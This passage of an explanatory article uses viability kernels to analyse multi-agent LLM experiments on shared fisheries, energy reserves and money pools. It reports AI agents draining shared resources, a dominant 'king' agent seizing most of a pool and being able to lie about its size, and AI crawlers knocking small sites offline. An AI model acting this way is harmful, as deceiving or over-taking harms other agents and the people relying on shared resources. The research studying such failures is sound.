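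In the first fishery, every run started inside the kernel, so all 19 failures without laws and all 10 with laws were avoidable. Rehm reports a p-value of 0.035 for the improvement from laws, but this rises to 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons, so the improvement is less certain than it looks.

In the second fishery, the best plan described earlier gets all five agents through the twelve rounds with savings left over. The lake didn't have to start full, since 76 fish would have been enough. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept all five agents alive in two of its five runs without laws, which confirms that the task was possible. The failures in the other 38 runs without laws were avoidable, at least if the agents knew how far the capacity would fall. An agent that expects the capacity to stay at 100 has much less reason to save.

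In the third fishery, by contrast, there are no laws, so the agents can't exile anybody and need 35 fish every round. Even the best plan leaves them 11 fish short in the last round, so 0% was the only possible score and doesn't measure how well they played. Judging by the percentages alone, the second and third fisheries would seem about equally hard.

### Catching too much and catching too little

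Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all five runs in the first fishery. It took more than 50 fish in every round, and the lake lasted 2.6 rounds on average. It succeeded in four of five runs with laws. The kernel was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from behaviour.

Mistral Large 3 also failed all five runs, but for the opposite reason. Its agents together never took more than 50 fish in a round. A full lake refills completely after a catch of 50 or less, so the lake must have been full at the start of every round. But on average 3.4 of the five agents still starved. A monitor that tracked only the stock would have detected no problem. The regulation map excludes catches that leave agents starving, because it sets a lower limit on the catch as well as an upper one and requires that each agent get at least 7 fish.

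Rehm's overshoot measure, which counts the rounds when the group takes more than half of the lake's capacity, is a poor guide to how well the group does in the second fishery. Without laws, Qwen 3.5 Flash overshot in 59% of rounds and was the only model to have everybody survive, while Mistral Large 3 overshot in under 7% of rounds and never had everybody survive. The plan that leaves the most savings overshoots in each of the first three rounds.

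Steady restraint can also fail when the lake shrinks. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run of the first fishery, catching a total of 420 fish each time, exactly what five agents need for twelve rounds. It never succeeded in the second fishery, where a steady catch of 35 per round leaves nothing saved for later.

### A deadline for shrinking the group

Groups with laws could survive the third fishery by removing members, if exile counts as a permitted exit. The kernels show how late they can do this. Suppose all five agents take exactly 7 fish a round and save nothing.

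| Harvests by all five agents | Stock before the next harvest | Agents the lake can still feed forever |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 4 |
| 4 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 1 |

Removing one agent is enough after the third harvest, but two rounds later the group has to remove four. Rehm's results fit this pattern. All seven runs that first removed an agent in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one in six of those that waited until the seventh round or later. Rehm treats this as only suggestive, because the numbers are small and groups that legislate early may be healthier to begin with. A group that saved as much as possible in the early rounds could have fed all five agents through the ninth harvest, then removed one and fed the other four forever.

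In the third fishery, the agents proposed 118 valid exile laws whose preview named the members to be removed, and passed two. In a controlled test, Rehm put versions of one exile law to a vote. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only if the stock fell further, and the ballot therefore named nobody, 54.7% were in favour. The agents therefore often had a safe policy on the ballot, but their votes depended heavily on how it was presented.

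In the third fishery, the only successful run with laws succeeded because of a law that removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it. Three of the four removed agents voted for the law. The run still counts as survival without starvation.

Rehm also gave some groups a treasury of 100 units at the start. A lake of 56 fish supplies 28 a round, which is 7 fewer than five agents need. The treasury can cover that shortfall for 14 rounds, so all five can survive the twelve rounds even if they save nothing early on. But the agents had to pass a law to release the money, and only 11 of the 40 groups avoided starvation. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept all five agents alive in every run, while five of the eight models failed every time. These failures were avoidable, unlike those of the groups that had neither laws nor a treasury.

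Two other changes helped for different reasons. Extended reasoning also produced 11 successes in 40, all in groups that removed members. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote produced six.

### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested agents that could not talk or vote. Four copies of one model act as households that share an energy reserve of up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Each household needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so the four are 11 kWh short in total. A household can draw on the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Expensive grid power covers any remaining need.

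The reserve refills each day by $rS(1 - S/K)$, where $S$ is the energy in it and $K$ its capacity. It refills fastest when half full, at a peak rate of $Y = rK/4$. The researchers varied $r$ so that the households' combined shortfall was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times this peak. Heavy use also wears out the reserve, lowering its capacity. The researchers explained this in the prompt and told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They didn't ask the agents to preserve the reserve or tell them that the run would last 24 rounds.

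The kernel for this system is easy to approximate if we ignore wear and the households' own batteries. If the four draw a total of $q$ each night, the smallest reserve that can sustain this is

$$S_{\min} = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{q}{Y}}\right),$$

the lower of the two levels at which refilling equals the draw. If $q$ is greater than $Y$, no reserve is large enough. The last column of the table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a range across GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs for each.

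| Demand relative to peak refill | Smallest reserve for full service | Smallest reserve if each household switches off 1 kWh | Measured shortfall below half full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.6 kWh | 9.0 kWh | 0% |
| 1.0 | 30 kWh | 11.9 kWh | 0% to 0.5% |
| 1.1 | none | 13.6 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| 1.2 | none | 15.4 kWh | 39% to 58% |

Every run began with 30 kWh in reserve. The agents preserved the reserve when full service was sustainable and drained it when it wasn't. At the highest level of scarcity, 29 of the 30 runs emptied it, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The same households bore the consequences later in the run, drawing at least 93% of their grid power in the second half.

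To find out whether the agents could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues searched for a single fixed rule that all four households could follow. In each of the four conditions, they found one under which the reserve never closed below half full. Even at the highest scarcity, where the households together need 11 kWh and the reserve can supply 9.17 kWh, each has to give up only about half a kilowatt-hour a night, or slightly more once wear is included.

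#### What a full kernel would add

One successful trajectory proves that its starting state is viable, which is enough to call the collapses avoidable. It doesn't show when recovery became impossible for each group. The third column of the table gives an approximate answer for groups whose members will each switch off 1 kWh but no more. At the highest scarcity, such a group can recover from 16 kWh but not from 15. An analyst with the full kernel, including wear and the batteries, could find the round in which recovery became impossible in each run.

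The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, but a group well below that level, at 20 kWh, can still recover with modest cuts. The measured shortfall is therefore a sensible measure of how depleted the reserve is, but not of how much danger the group is in.

The point of no return also depends on what the households count as essential. Only 7 kWh of each household's nightly demand is inflexible, and its own daytime surplus covers that. If inflexible demand were the only requirement, every state would be viable, even with an empty reserve.

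A kernel can't explain why the agents failed. The researchers compared the agents with simulated players that look after only their own service. These players sustain the reserve if each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, but drain it under scarcity if each round counts for only 90% as much. The language models' results looked more like those of the 90% players. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce this pattern. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but didn't help the other two models.

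### Who could have prevented the collapse

Rehm's fishery is a variant of GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its three scenarios, agents share a renewable resource, and even the best model in the original study sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. GovSim agents don't need a minimum catch to survive, and the resource collapses only when it falls below 5 units. At any higher level, a group can prevent collapse by taking nothing, so every collapse in GovSim was avoidable.

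*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much behaviour can change while the kernel stays fixed. In its GovSim runs, five copies of a Qwen3.5 model shared a resource without communicating. With a standard prompt, the resource lasted for 26.5% of the twelve rounds on average. It lasted for 85.2% when the prompt told each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, but only 32.2% when the prompt asked the agents to predict each other's moves. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that expects the others to harvest takes this as a reason to harvest first.

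#### Unequal power

When agents have unequal powers, a single kernel can't show who could have prevented a collapse. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool that starts at $120 and doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains after a round. In one version, a "boss" moves last and may take up to $30, like everyone else. In another, a "king" moves last and may take everything left.

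| Who cooperates | Safe pools with a boss | Safe pools with a king |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents | $12 to $120 | $12 to $120 |
| Only the three subordinates | $60 to $120 | none |

The first row shows the joint kernel, and the second shows the guaranteed kernel, which treats the dominant agent as uncontrolled. Under a boss, the subordinates could have protected the pool by themselves. From a full pool, each could have taken $9 a round forever, because the boss's $30 brings the total to $57 and the remaining $63 grows back to $120. Under a king, nothing they did could have guaranteed the pool's survival.

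Across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than with four equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-5 sustained the pool in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king. GPT-4o sustained it in all five runs of both versions because its king showed restraint. That result depended on one agent's good behaviour rather than a property of the system, so a reviewer couldn't rely on it after somebody replaced the model.

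#### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as computer programs, then ran the programs in groups of up to 256. In their resource game, each agent takes either its full share of the stock or half of that share, and the stock never shrinks if every agent takes half.

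If a fraction $p$ of the agents hold back, they leave $pS/2$ of the stock $S$. The remainder can at most triple, so the next stock is at most $3pS/2$. So if fewer than two-thirds of the agents hold back each round, the stock shrinks towards zero from any starting level. This threshold is the same for every group size, and the researchers scaled the resource to the group, so a group of 64 faces the same problem per agent as a group of four.

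Willis and colleagues simulated users who copy the model and instructions of other users whose agents earn more. After many rounds of copying, groups of four achieved 91% of the possible range of total reward, and groups of 64 achieved 15%. The researchers suggest that a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperative agents, which earn more and are copied, and that this almost never happens in a large group. The resource was equally sustainable in both cases, so the kernel would not have predicted the difference.

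### From fish to shared computing

The failure rates in these experiments may not hold for the strongest current models. The viability kernels don't depend on which AI model the agents use, so they will still apply if someone repeats the experiments with stronger models.

The resources are a bigger limitation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention computing capacity and rate-limited infrastructure as real counterparts to their reserve, and Willis and colleagues begin with a rate-limited service that many AI assistants share. But a typical rate limit refills by a fixed amount, however much is left. Suppose a group needs $d$ requests a minute and its allowance grows by $r$ a minute. If $r$ is at least $d$, the group can continue forever from any allowance that covers the current minute. If $r$ is less than $d$, it must eventually run out. The allowance therefore has no intermediate level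 like the stock of 69 fish, which looks healthy but is already doomed.

Such states appear when heavy use damages the supply itself. Willis and colleagues cite AI crawlers that competed for training data and knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. A backlog of jobs can have a similar effect if agents respond to delays by sending more requests. A designer should therefore measure how the resource recovers from heavy use before reusing a safe operating region worked out for a fishery.

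None of these experiments put a kernel-based filter around the agents. The closest intervention is a GovSim prompt, also used in the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that states how much the group can take without shrinking the resource. The prompt informs agents but doesn't constrain them, and knowing the limit may not be enough. In Borah's tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions about it, but as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first or second round.

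Rehm's first fishery would make a good test. A filter that held the total catch to $S - 35$ would have prevented every collapse of the lake, including Claude Haiku 4.5's. It wouldn't have saved Mistral Large 3's agents, who starved while the lake was full, unless it also raised catches that were too small. In the second fishery, the same filter would leave the agents no safe catch once the capacity fell to 65, so the filter would need a region that accounts for capacity, savings and the number of rounds left.
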